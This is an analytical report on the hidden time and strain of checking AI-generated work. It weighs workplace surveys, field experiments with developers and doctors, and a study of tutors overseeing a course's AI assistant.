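IT Pro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it* reports that people's jobs became broader, with product managers writing code and researchers taking on engineering tasks. Many found this empowering, and the company had less need to hire staff or bring in outside help. Reduced hiring can leave work unrecorded, because a vacancy that never opens looks like a saving even though existing staff are doing at least some of the work.

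Work also spread into breaks. Employees sent the AI a prompt at lunch, before a meeting or in the evening when an idea came to them. Each prompt took little effort, but the day lost some of its natural stopping points. Employees also kept more tasks going at the same time, leaving AI processes running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. Some ran several agents at once.

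Ye was most surprised that people talked about momentum while they were prompting and experimenting, but looking back, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Landymore's *Researchers Studied What Happens When Workplaces Seriously Embrace AI* repeats a quote from the researchers' article, in which an employee who had expected to save time and work less said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

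Some of the company's employees with little programming experience were "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI system and letting it write the code. Engineers then had to review and correct the results and coach the people who had produced them. A formal code review records the reviewer's name, but much of this work happened in chat threads or in quick desk conversations that left no record for a manager to count.

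Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which AI speeds up some tasks, expectations of speed rise, and people rely on AI more and then attempt a wider range of work. Ye told Counts that extra effort gradually becomes standard performance. She warned that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgment and increase errors, and that employers may struggle to tell real productivity gains from a pace that staff can't sustain.

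As a remedy, the researchers propose an "AI practice", a set of deliberate habits about when and how to use the tools. Before a major decision, a team would pause to hear one counterargument or to link the choice to the organisation's goals. Teams would also save non-urgent AI outputs for set times and keep time free for uninterrupted work and for talking to each other. These habits might well slow the cycle. They do much less for the engineers, who would still have to fix half-finished code even if it arrived in batches, because none of the habits involves recording the reviewing or setting aside time for it.

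### Who chose the extra work?

The company left AI use up to its staff, so the study is weak evidence that employers impose new duties. But one person's voluntary use of AI can create nearly compulsory checking work for a colleague, without any manager ordering it. If a product manager writes code out of curiosity, an engineer who refuses to look at it could let faulty software through or appear unhelpful.

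The choice may also shrink over time. If managers come to expect the broader role, a product manager who stops writing code will seem to be doing less. The study therefore better supports the claim that employees gradually become reviewers, without their employer ever deciding to appoint them, than the claim that employers impose the role.

Even that claim rests on a study of a single firm in an industry that adopted AI early. The study had no comparison group and was still in progress when the researchers described it in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Other evidence points to milder effects. In a six-month experiment across 66 firms, researchers gave randomly chosen workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours, and the researchers detected no change in the number or mix of their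 tasks. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports similar results from a Gallup survey. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, and most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort.

These findings make it hard to argue that AI intensifies everybody's work. They are weaker evidence about checking, which may fall heavily on a few people and barely affect the average. If one engineer reviews the code that eight colleagues write with AI, eight of the nine can truthfully report that AI has saved them time. The researchers also gave the tool to individuals, and the results might differ if an employer reorganised a whole team around it.

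In software, more output seems to go with longer hours. Scientific American reports an analysis of more than 500 developers by Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells tools for tracking engineering teams. With AI, they merged 27.2% more pull requests (packages of code approved for inclusion in a project) and submitted 19.6% more work outside their usual hours. Multitudes can't show that AI caused either increase. Its founder, Lauren Peate, says developers described more pressure to get work done.

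### How checking passes to the recipient

AI changes when it makes sense for a writer to stop, because it quickly produces a respectable-looking first draft that further effort improves only slowly. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) found that some people respond by stopping too soon. For 36% of the creators in their research, AI improved the quality of the work for any given amount of time, yet the finished product was worse. Most of this group (30% of all the creators) had also spent less time on it. The researchers see this as a strategic decision to stop when more effort brings little return.

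Stopping early is even more tempting when somebody else will finish the job. For example, a surveyor at the housing association might ask an AI tool to summarise a flat's repair history and forward the summary after a glance. The caseworker would then spend 20 minutes finding out that two of the repairs were done next door. The surveyor has saved half an hour and may say so in a staff survey, while the caseworker's 20 minutes count as ordinary work on a complaint.

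Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University named this sort of material "workslop" in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. They define it as AI-generated content that passes for good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. As Futurism reports, they drew on a continuing survey of 1,150 full-time US employees in several industries. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month, and these people estimated that it made up about 15% of the content they received at work. Peers mostly sent it to each other, but managers also received it from their staff and sent it to them.

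The survey has serious weaknesses. It gave people an unflattering definition and asked them to remember examples, which probably brought irritating cases to mind. Recipients often have to guess whether a colleague used AI. The survey also didn't establish how much poor work the same people received before AI. BetterUp sells coaching, so it may gain from attention to bad habits at work. The headline of 404 Media's *AI workslop is killing productivity and making workers miserable* goes well beyond the data, because the survey didn't compare the recipients' losses with the time that senders saved. The survey does support the claim that many workers believe they are cleaning up after colleagues' AI use.

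Hubstaff asked a plainer question in its poll and got a similar result. Among AI users, 53% said that at least once a month they received AI work from colleagues that needed substantial correction. This is also a vendor's poll that relies on people's memories, but the question doesn't depend on a term like "workslop".

People who receive work may not know that they are checking AI output. In a survey covered by Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026), 39% of workers said they had handed in work without disclosing that they had used AI, and 30% said they had accepted praise for results that came largely from AI. Most workplaces don't require workers to disclose AI use.

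An experiment in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, by the software company Atlassian, suggests that people have good reason not to say they used AI. In it, 961 US knowledge workers judged identical pieces of writing. Those who learned that AI had helped rated the writer as lazier and less principled, and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them. But if the sender doesn't mention AI, the recipient can't judge how closely to check the work, and would have no reason to record the time under "AI review" even if such a code existed.

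The most direct evidence that checking goes unrecorded comes from *Two Views of the Same Transformation*, a white paper published in September 2026. All Tech Is Human, a non-profit, produced it with a technology ethics laboratory run by the University of Notre Dame and IBM. In July, the two organisations held one workshop for mid-level professionals introducing AI to their teams and another for senior leaders, and asked both groups mirrored questions.

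In *'Invisible work' of AI falls disproportionately to middle managers, women*, Husler reports that participants said AI had created tasks that often didn't appear in job descriptions, performance reviews or the organisation's main measures of performance. These tasks included reviewing AI outputs, training colleagues, coordinating between departments and turning a general AI strategy into something a team could use. The researchers call this "glue work", and middle managers frequently said they did it. Some executives wondered whether they would need middle managers in future, but worried about losing the mentoring and training they provide.

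In *Invisible work of AI adoption*, the consultant Neely (2026) notes that some staff called their checking "babysitting AI slop". Neely argues that a productivity gain may be real for the person who generates the output but largely offset by extra work for the next person. An employer that measures only the first person's productivity will overstate the benefit.

Two workshops can show that unrecorded checking happens and what it looks like, but not how common it is. People who attend an event about AI and work may also be unusually aware of the problem. The finding about women needs particular care because the headline states it as fact, but the article attributes it to "some participants".

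### What managers hear about AI

Staff could tell managers how much checking they do, but many have reasons to make AI sound easier to use than it is. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US workers by Visier, which sells workforce analytics. Forty-eight per cent admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, and 45% felt pressure to use the tools. Andrea Derler, Visier's principal of research, says exaggeration is more likely where employers have mandated AI or where workers feel their use of it affects how managers judge them. Workers who have exaggerated their expertise will probably hesitate to report time spent fixing the tool's mistakes.

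This kind of pretence may be declining. In *Workers are lying less about AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a survey by the software company WalkMe in which the share of people who had pretended to know about AI fell from 45.2% to 28.3%. WalkMe's chief executive suspects that unearned confidence has replaced the pretence. That would not help managers, because sincere overconfidence is just as misleading and harder to spot.

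These surveys are only indirect evidence, because workers who exaggerate their expertise may not exaggerate the time AI saves. Glean's *Work AI Index* (2026), a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, is closer to direct evidence. Three-quarters said AI made them more productive, but only 13% saw significantly better performance in their organisation. Workers may be overestimating their own gains, or colleagues' checking may be cancelling them out. Most employees may also be poorly placed to judge their organisation's performance. Ranganathan co-wrote the index, so it isn't fully independent of the Berkeley study.

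Workers can also understate how well AI works. In the Hubstaff poll, 39% of AI users said they used the time they saved to finish earlier. These workers have a reason to keep quiet about how well the tool works, because their targets might go up. Managers who rely on what staff volunteer may therefore hear too much good news from some people and too little from others.

### Don't roles adjust in time?

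A sceptical employer could reply that every tool changes jobs. Spreadsheets gave accountants formulas to check, and few job descriptions mentioned this checking. Employers write job descriptions broadly so they don't have to revise them for each new program. Eventually people learn the tool and drop the checks that never find anything, and new recruits see the resulting job as normal.

*How is this time different?*, by the MIT research group mitgenerationai, finds that some principles from earlier automation still apply to the human in the loop: jobs should let people learn and improve, help them judge how far to trust the system, and keep their mental workload manageable. Some workers have already benefited from AI. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), two-thirds of regular AI users said it had improved their job satisfaction, although 41% reported a greater mental load.

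But somebody has to do the work those principles describe, and BCG concludes that jobs are changing faster than companies are redesigning them. Nearly half of its respondents said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. BCG sells advice on redesigning work, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies need to do more of it.

Roles change when someone with the power to change them sees a problem. Overtime bills and empty posts are easy to see, but when salaried staff fit checking in around other tasks, the extra work may go unnoticed until someone resigns or makes a serious mistake, and managers may then blame something else. The tools also keep changing, so last year's workload may be a poor guide to this year's. A better model may need fewer corrections per letter, but the employer may use it to produce many more letters.

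The US limit on how many slides a cancer screener may examine in a day shows how pressure to adjust workloads can come from outside the workplace. Congress tightened the law in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked screeners had missed cancers.

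## How much time does checking take?

Employers usually hear how much time AI saves on a first draft. A worker's week depends on the net time saving, which is what remains after prompting, checking and repair:

net saving per item = *H* − (*P* + *C* + *r* × *R*)

*H* is the time an item takes by hand, *P* is the time to prompt the tool, and *C* is the time to check the result. The share of outputs that need repair is *r*, and *R* is the time each repair takes.

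Suppose a surveyor at the housing association needs 60 minutes to write an inspection report by hand. With an AI tool, the surveyor spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 20 minutes checking the draft against notes and photographs. Three drafts in ten need a 30-minute repair, which adds an average of 9 minutes per report. The net saving is 60 − (5 + 20 + 9), or 26 minutes. A manager who counts only the prompting time would put the saving at 55 minutes.

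The surveyor still saves a good deal of time, since ten reports a week used to take ten hours and now take 5 hours 40 minutes. But if the association responds by asking for more than 17 reports a week, the work takes longer than it used to. At 30 reports, the total is 17 hours. Checking takes ten of those hours, as long as the surveyor once spent writing all the reports.

Thirty reports would have taken 30 hours by hand, so the tool has made the surveyor more productive but has also lengthened the surveyor's week. A manager who looks only at time per report will miss the longer week.

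The formula leaves out the time spent rereading repaired reports. If the surveyor spends ten minutes on each, the average saving falls by another three minutes. *H* also has to include the checking that people did before AI. A surveyor who wrote a report by hand presumably reread it, and an employer that leaves out that time will count some existing checking as added work.

One check can sometimes serve many people. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials for a university course, favours having a named tutor check them before release rather than leaving this to students, particularly in large introductory courses, where checking takes the least time per student. A 20-minute check of a handout for 300 students works out at four seconds per student, but the time spent checking a letter to one tenant can't be spread in this way.

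The length of an output is a poor guide to *C*. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which concerns scientific research, the time needed depends on how novel the material is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and the consequences of a mistake. The surveyor might check two pages of room descriptions in a few minutes, then need a site visit to check one sentence about a load-bearing wall, which would take just as long whether the sentence was right or wrong.

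### When is a check finished?

In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why checking time is hard to estimate. People generally know when something they are writing is done, or at least good enough, but when they check something they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take, so they have no obvious place to stop.

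Feigh uses "verification burden" to mean the time and mental energy involved in checking, and links the term to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses it for the workload, time, mental intensity and coordination that checking requires, of which the formula counts only the time.

Basic probability helps to explain the stopping problem. Suppose 20 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error, and a careful read catches 80% of those errors. The surveyor finds 16 faulty drafts and misses four. Of the 84 drafts that look clean, about 5% still contain a serious error. An equally effective second read would cut that figure to about 1%, but it would also use up most of the 26 minutes saved.

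Whether 5% is acceptable depends on the error, since a wrong paint colour hardly matters but a missed note about asbestos could be dangerous. In practice, the surveyor doesn't know how often the tool is wrong or how often a careful read catches its errors, so they have to guess when to stop checking.

The checker must also correct any errors they find and then check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work. Short repair times may therefore mean that people gave up on the harder repairs. In another study she cites, seeing the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Checking is probably slowest and least reliable when workers use AI for tasks beyond their expertise.

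Feigh's article is an opinion piece that draws on earlier studies. She writes that those studies "do not establish that there is a universal verification 'tax'".

### What surveys count as checking

Software companies have been less cautious. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Work AI Index 2026*, the report on the Glean survey, that people spend 6.4 hours a week "botsitting". Workday's *Beyond Productivity* estimates that rework takes up 37% of the time AI saves. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (2026) reports further polls by Sage, Foxit and insightsoftware. The U.S. Census Bureau, which has no commercial interest in the results, provides a comparison in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

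| Survey | Sponsor's business | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean, from Hinds and colleagues | AI tools that draw on company documents | Supplying context, supervising outputs, debugging, cleaning up | 6.4 hours a week, including 2.2 supervising outputs |
| Workday | Personnel and finance software | Time fixing poor AI output received from others, against one's own time saved | 37% |
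| Sage, from Accounting Today | Accounting software | "Verification activities" by finance professionals | 15 hours a week or more for 48% of them |
| Foxit, from Accounting Today | Document software | Time validating or reviewing AI output | 4 hours 20 minutes a week for executives, 3 hours 50 minutes for other users |
| insightsoftware, from Accounting Today | Financial reporting software | How often checking creates extra work | "Frequently" for 20%, "sometimes" for 63% |
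| U.S. Census Bureau | None | Extra hours the past week's work would have taken without AI | Under one hour for 25%, one to two hours for 31% |

These results differ so much mainly because the surveys measured different things. The Glean figure of 6.4 hours includes more than checking. Workers spent 2.3 hours giving the AI context, which belongs with prompting, and 1.7 hours debugging, which is closer to repair. Only the 2.2 hours they spent supervising outputs is plainly checking, so quoting 6.4 hours as checking time overstates it almost threefold.

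The same workers said AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. Subtracting 6.4 from 11 gives their net saving only if the 11 hours is a gross figure. Paul Leonardi, a co-author, seems to think it is. He told the Miami Herald, in *AI is cutting hours of office work*, that most people don't realise how long they spend working on the tools to get the savings they report.

Glean's survey is large, and its report is fairly open about its limits. The fieldwork ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered people who do most of their work on a computer. The sample leans towards senior staff, heavy AI users and technology firms, and every figure relies on respondents' memory. Feeding context to AI tools is the largest item in the botsitting total, and Glean's business is supplying that context. Yet workers in what the report calls "context-rich" organisations spent only 9% less of their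 AI time botsitting. People who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time botsitting, compared with 33% for those who didn't, so not all of these hours should be treated as waste.

Workday's 37% is harder to interpret. In November 2025, Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people at large organisations who used AI or had direct exposure to it in their work. Respondents estimated the time AI saved them each week and the time they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI outputs "received from others". Workday took the midpoints of the ranges people chose and divided the total time spent on poor outputs by the total time saved.

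Suppose the caseworker saves five hours a week by drafting letters with AI and spends two hours rewriting summaries that the surveyor generated. Workday's method gives a rate of 40%. But those two hours were spent on somebody else's output, and the calculation omits the time the caseworker spent checking their own letters and reading outputs that turned out to be fine. The actual share of saved time that goes to checking could be well above or below 37%.

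The fact that the poor work came from other people is often left out. Pavese, a workplace psychologist at Workday, writes in *Stop Chasing AI Speed* that 37% of the time saved is "silently lost to rework", without mentioning whose work it was. The original report also gives two conflicting versions of a related figure. It says in one place that 77% of the keenest users check AI output with more rigour than human work, and in another that they check it with "the same or more" rigour. The second version could describe people who haven't changed their habits.

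*AI Debt*, an article on the hidden costs of generative AI, recommends measuring the whole workflow and not just one user's savings. None of these surveys does that. For the housing association, it would mean following one inspection report from the surveyor's prompt to the caseworker's final letter and adding up the time everyone spent on it.

Sage's figures are by far the highest. Nearly one in five finance professionals reported spending more than 30 hours a week on verification, which is most of a full-time job. Checking may be the main job for some of them, since accountants reconciled and tested figures long before AI. Sage's list of activities also includes recovering explanations, handling exceptions and reviewing governance, which go well beyond reading an output. The poll may be a better measure of how much of finance work is checking than of how much checking AI has added.

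In Foxit's poll, the time spent checking AI output roughly equalled the time saved. Executives said they saved 4 hours 36 minutes and spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating, a gain of 16 minutes. Other users had a net loss of 14 minutes. Respondents gave both figures from memory, so differences this small could easily be errors of recall. Foxit sells document software, so it has an obvious interest in dissatisfaction with other people's AI documents, and its head of marketing has since written about the research in TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity*.

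In March 2026 the Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. This is a better question because it asks about finished work, so the answers should already account for checking and repair. More than half put the saving at two hours or less, far below Glean's figure of 11. However, people had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and the survey question didn't measure checking time separately.

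Glean's figure of 2.2 hours is probably the most useful single survey estimate of the time office workers spend checking AI output, because it measures checking separately from other tasks. But it is an average of what workers remembered, so it would be a poor basis for planning any particular job.

### What company records can measure

Records made as work happens don't rely on people remembering how long checking took. Most of the available records come from software development, where systems log who reviewed what and when.

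*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the target in the tenth month.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

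Review load can double without doubling the hours people spend on it. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also wrote less. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. It seems unlikely that people doubled their careful reading without finding more to say, though a reviewer may have read such a request carefully and found nothing to add.

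The study's closest measure of review time is the delay between the first human review and merging. After He and colleagues allowed for the author, the month and the size of the change, this delay was about 20% longer for pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI than for others. The delay is elapsed time, so a request that stays open from Monday to Wednesday may have taken only ten minutes to read.

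AI-labelled requests received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't appear to come from authors redoing their work. The researchers think it arises because AI speeds up the writing while review capacity stays the same, so work piles up waiting for review. They also caution that AI-labelled requests may differ from others in ways they couldn't measure.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* predicts that checking will be lighter in software engineering than in fields such as healthcare, because automated tests do much of the verification. That may be true of each change, but people at this company had far more to review even after automation took over much of the work.

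A smaller experiment came closer to measuring checking time. In 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced open-source developers a total of 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Afterwards, they believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys of time saved.

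Feigh writes that completion times in this trial rose when it included a verification step. But the trial compared tasks with and without AI, so its results can't show whether checking caused the slowdown. METR's more informative screen recordings show that, when AI was available, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That would be about 11 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. Prompting, waiting for the tool and idle time made up much of the rest. The developers used early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well, where AI had less to offer.

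### New tasks in Danish workplaces

In late 2023 and 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists, accountants and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reports that users saved about 3% of their working time on average. That is a little over an hour in a 37-hour week, close to what many Americans told the Census Bureau.

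AI chatbots had also created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who didn't use chatbots themselves. Some of these tasks involved checking, such as reviewing the quality of AI output. Teachers had begun trying to detect whether pupils had used AI for their homework, a task that didn't result from an employer buying a tool. The figure also includes other new work, such as writing prompts, and it counts workers rather than the hours they spent.

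Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. A later version of the paper, which follows workers for two years after ChatGPT arrived, still rules out average effects larger than about 2%. This is strong evidence that AI had not yet lengthened the paid working week, but weaker evidence about unrecorded work, because a caseworker who checks drafts over lunch has the same recorded hours as before. The survey answers also describe tools that are now old.

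### Savings that survive the checking

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They are a good test of whether AI saves time once checking is counted, because a doctor has to review and sign each note. In a 2025 trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. The electronic record system timed how long the doctors spent in each note, including any time spent reading and correcting a draft.

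Doctors using one of the products spent 9.5% less time per note than the comparison group. The researchers detected no difference for the other product. At the first product's rate, a doctor who spends 90 minutes a day on notes would save about nine minutes, even after checking the drafts. That is much less than one might expect from a tool that writes the whole draft.

Studies that report larger savings often measure only drafting time. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI tool cut drafting time by about 97% for applications to begin testing a new drug in people. Experts still had to clarify the emphasis, make sure the document was complete and correct its terminology. The 97% excludes that work, so the net saving depends on how long it took.

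Net savings can also be large because people check very little. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, professionals finished short writing tasks about 40% faster with ChatGPT, and independent graders rated their work more highly. About two-thirds of those who used it said they had submitted its first output without editing. That may be sensible for a short press release based on invented facts. A surveyor who did the same would save 55 minutes a report, but only until an unchecked error caused a problem.

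The best evidence of a gain on real work over a long period comes from He and colleagues. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by tracking colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. They estimate that AI raised output per developer to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features.

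These measures of quality are fairly crude and would miss a fault that surfaces a year later. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code, and the researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Foxit's suggestion that checking takes up nearly all the time AI saves. The six-month experiment with an AI tool across 66 firms also casts doubt on that suggestion.

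AI therefore seems to save time in many jobs even after checking is counted, though usually less than it saves on the first draft. The time saved tends to go to the writer rather than the reviewer.

### Do better models shrink the burden?

Most of these figures describe models that employers have since replaced, and METR's later data suggest that results can change quickly. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the original trial now appeared to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error included a small slowdown. Some developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true gain may well have been larger.

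Better models reduce *r*, the share of outputs that need repair. If it falls from 30% to 10%, the surveyor's average repair time drops from nine minutes to three, and the net saving rises from 26 minutes to 32. Eliminating every error would raise the saving only to 35 minutes if the surveyor still spent 20 minutes checking. Halving the checking time would raise it to 36, even with *r* still at 30%.

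Fewer errors don't necessarily shorten the reading, because the surveyor can't tell in advance which drafts are sound. When 30% of drafts are faulty, the surveyor reads for an average of 67 minutes to find each faulty one. At 10% it takes 200 minutes, and at 1% more than 33 hours. At some point checking only a sample becomes reasonable, but someone who is personally answerable for every output may not feel free to do that. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study, one participant described reading AI results "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it".

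The reading would take less time if the output were easier to check. If the tool linked each sentence of an inspection report to the photograph or note behind it, the surveyor might need ten minutes instead of 20. Sage's respondents appear to consider this when choosing where to use AI, starting with tasks whose outputs people can review and trace quickly.

Another option is to let AI do some of the checking, as the software company did on a large scale. Accounting Today describes an MIT paper that calls this a "tempting shortcut", because two systems that share the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. The risk depends on what is being checked. A second model can reliably confirm that the dates in a letter match those in the repair file, but it is less useful when the file itself is wrong and both models rely on it.

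The evidence on successive models is thin. He et al. looked at three major releases between September 2025 and February 2026 and found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of them. But by the last release, only 36 developers were still working without AI, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. It would also have missed any improvement that reached users and non-users alike, such as better automated review.

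The volume of AI output may affect checking time more than its accuracy does. *Managing Verification Debt* says that more capable models can help with verification but may also produce more interconnected material to verify, and may take researchers into fields they know less well. Workers sometimes add to the volume themselves. In the Hubstaff poll, reported by EconoTimes, 26% of AI users spent the time they saved on additional tasks. If a better model cut the surveyor's repairs to 10% and the association raised the target from 30 reports to 40, the weekly total would rise from 17 hours to 18 hours 40 minutes, including more than 13 hours of checking.

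## What does checking do to the people who do it?

At 30 reports a week, the surveyor spends ten hours checking AI drafts. A timesheet could record those hours, but not whether the work is tiring, dull or satisfying, which can vary widely between people who work the same hours. Researchers have mostly studied these effects by asking workers how they feel, and sometimes how they expect to feel.

### The "brain fry" survey

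In January 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. The respondents worked at large companies, according to *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, BCG's notice of the *Harvard Business Review* article that followed in March. BCG's finding that AI had improved job satisfaction comes from a different survey.

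The researchers define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. They asked people whether they had ever experienced it, and 14% of those who used AI said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). That figure includes anyone who had experienced it even once. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slow decisions. After a long session with AI, one finance director could no longer tell whether the result made sense and had to leave it until the next day.

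The 14% covers every kind of heavy AI use, but the results on oversight are closer to the caseworker's situation. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight said they put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text a language model has written, which is most of what the caseworker now does with letters.

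These percentages compare scores on rating scales. On a five-point scale, a 14% increase in effort would raise a score of 3.0 to about 3.4, which is noticeable but not dramatic.

Fatigue also rose where AI had increased a person's overall workload. Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds* reports that the researchers think oversight and extra workload together widen a worker's "sphere of accountability". The worker has to pay attention to more outcomes, across more tools, in the same amount of time, which is close to how a worker experiences job creep.

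Among AI users with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. In a company with 1,000 AI users, 140 would have brain fry at the survey's rate, and about 13 more of them would intend to leave than at their colleagues' rate. If brain fry causes the difference, the harm is real but modest.

The survey also found that people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. Burnout here means emotional exhaustion, whereas brain fry is a short-term strain on attention and memory. Accounts of the survey differ on whether handing over routine tasks also reduces brain fry. Axios reports that it can, but Search Engine Journal and the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, both report that mental fatigue was no lower. If they are right, the caseworker could like the job better now that a machine does the routine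 typing, but still be mentally tired from reading drafts.

Managers seem to affect how mentally tired workers get. Mental fatigue was 15% lower among workers whose managers took time to answer questions about AI, and 5% higher among those left to work the tools out alone. Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, one of the researchers, gives these figures in theworkforward's *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter whose author advises BCG. People who thought their organisation expected more of them because of AI scored 12% higher on fatigue.

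Workers who felt that their employer valued work-life balance had fatigue scores 28% lower. This was the largest gap, more than twice the difference associated with high oversight, and it had little to do with AI. A decent employer may protect people from most of the strain, or people who like their employer may give more positive answers to every question.

### Why the survey can't show cause

All these figures come from the same people answering at one time. Suppose the caseworker reports a lot of oversight and a lot of fatigue. The checking may have caused the fatigue, but a tired person also finds the same tool harder to supervise and may rate its demands more highly. Or the housing association may be short of staff, which would leave everyone tired and with more drafts to check. Researchers can adjust for differences like this only if they have asked about them.

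Another weakness of the brain fry question is that respondents have to judge the cause of their fatigue, because the question is about fatigue "that results from" AI use. Someone who slept badly and then spent the afternoon using a chatbot will probably attribute their fatigue to the chatbot.

The finding about managers is open to the same doubts. Answering questions about AI may well reduce strain, but managers who have time to do so probably already run calmer departments.

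The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* points out that brain fry could be a passing stage while people get used to new tools. BCG's Julie Bedard told Rogelberg that too many companies add AI to people's existing responsibilities and should redesign roles instead. BCG sells that kind of advice, but her account of the problem looks reasonable, since Ranganathan and Ye saw something similar at a company they had no stake in.

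### The SMART model

A job can be bad for reasons other than fatigue. In 2024, Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight, who study how employers arrange work, published a model that groups the main qualities of a good job under five headings whose initials spell SMART.

*Stimulating* work uses a variety of skills and seems worth doing. Work offers *mastery* if people understand their role and find out how well they are doing it. *Autonomous* work lets them decide how and when to do it. *Relational* work connects them with colleagues and with the people it affects. Work is *tolerable* if the load is manageable and the demands don't conflict.

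An employer that gives the caseworker enough hours for checking mainly relieves time pressure. The caseworker could still be bored by checking dozens of similar drafts about leaking taps. They may never be told whether their corrections improved the tool, and they may lose touch with tenants whose letters they once answered in their own words.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran design workshops and then applied the model to the screens people use for oversight. They suggest, for example, letting overseers choose when to review. They also advise designers to consider whether an AI system that meets overseers' need for company through its manner also affects how well they oversee it.

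### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Faas and colleagues then used the five headings in a three-month study of a real oversight task, which appeared in October 2026. A computer science department had introduced an AI assistant that helped 159 students with weekly statistics exercises. Eight tutors, all advanced students, already held tutorials and graded exercises. They now also had to read anonymised logs of the assistant's chats and give written feedback on its behaviour in at least five conversations a week.

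A researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the tutors filled in four questionnaires and took part in two workshops. In week 9, the researchers made six changes to the software, so the tutors used the new version for about three weeks.

The tutors found the load manageable. They could choose which chats to read and skip most of them, and they rated their autonomy highly. Some still complained about the time. One tutor objected less to the time itself than to the task being "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". This tutor saw the job as helping students and said that overseeing the assistant "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor".

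Boredom was a common complaint. Six tutors called the work repetitive in the first workshop and all eight did in the second. They used words such as "tedious" and "like a chore". In the questionnaires, however, the tutors on average rated oversight about as stimulating as their ordinary tutoring. This may be partly because the questionnaire measured whether the work took thought and a variety of skills, and reading a chat for subtle faults takes thought even when it is dull.

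The tutors also couldn't see whether their feedback did any good. The lecturer wanted to judge its quality before letting it alter what students saw, so the feedback changed the assistant only once, in week 9. Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor's questionnaire showed the increase in feeling capable that usually comes with practice, and some tutors' ratings fell.

The tutors also disagreed about what good behaviour was. One realised they had marked something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another.

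| Change to the software | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors pick chats by length and other features | Tutors valued the control and found the work more interesting, but still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat for the others to discuss | Gave them a sense of community |
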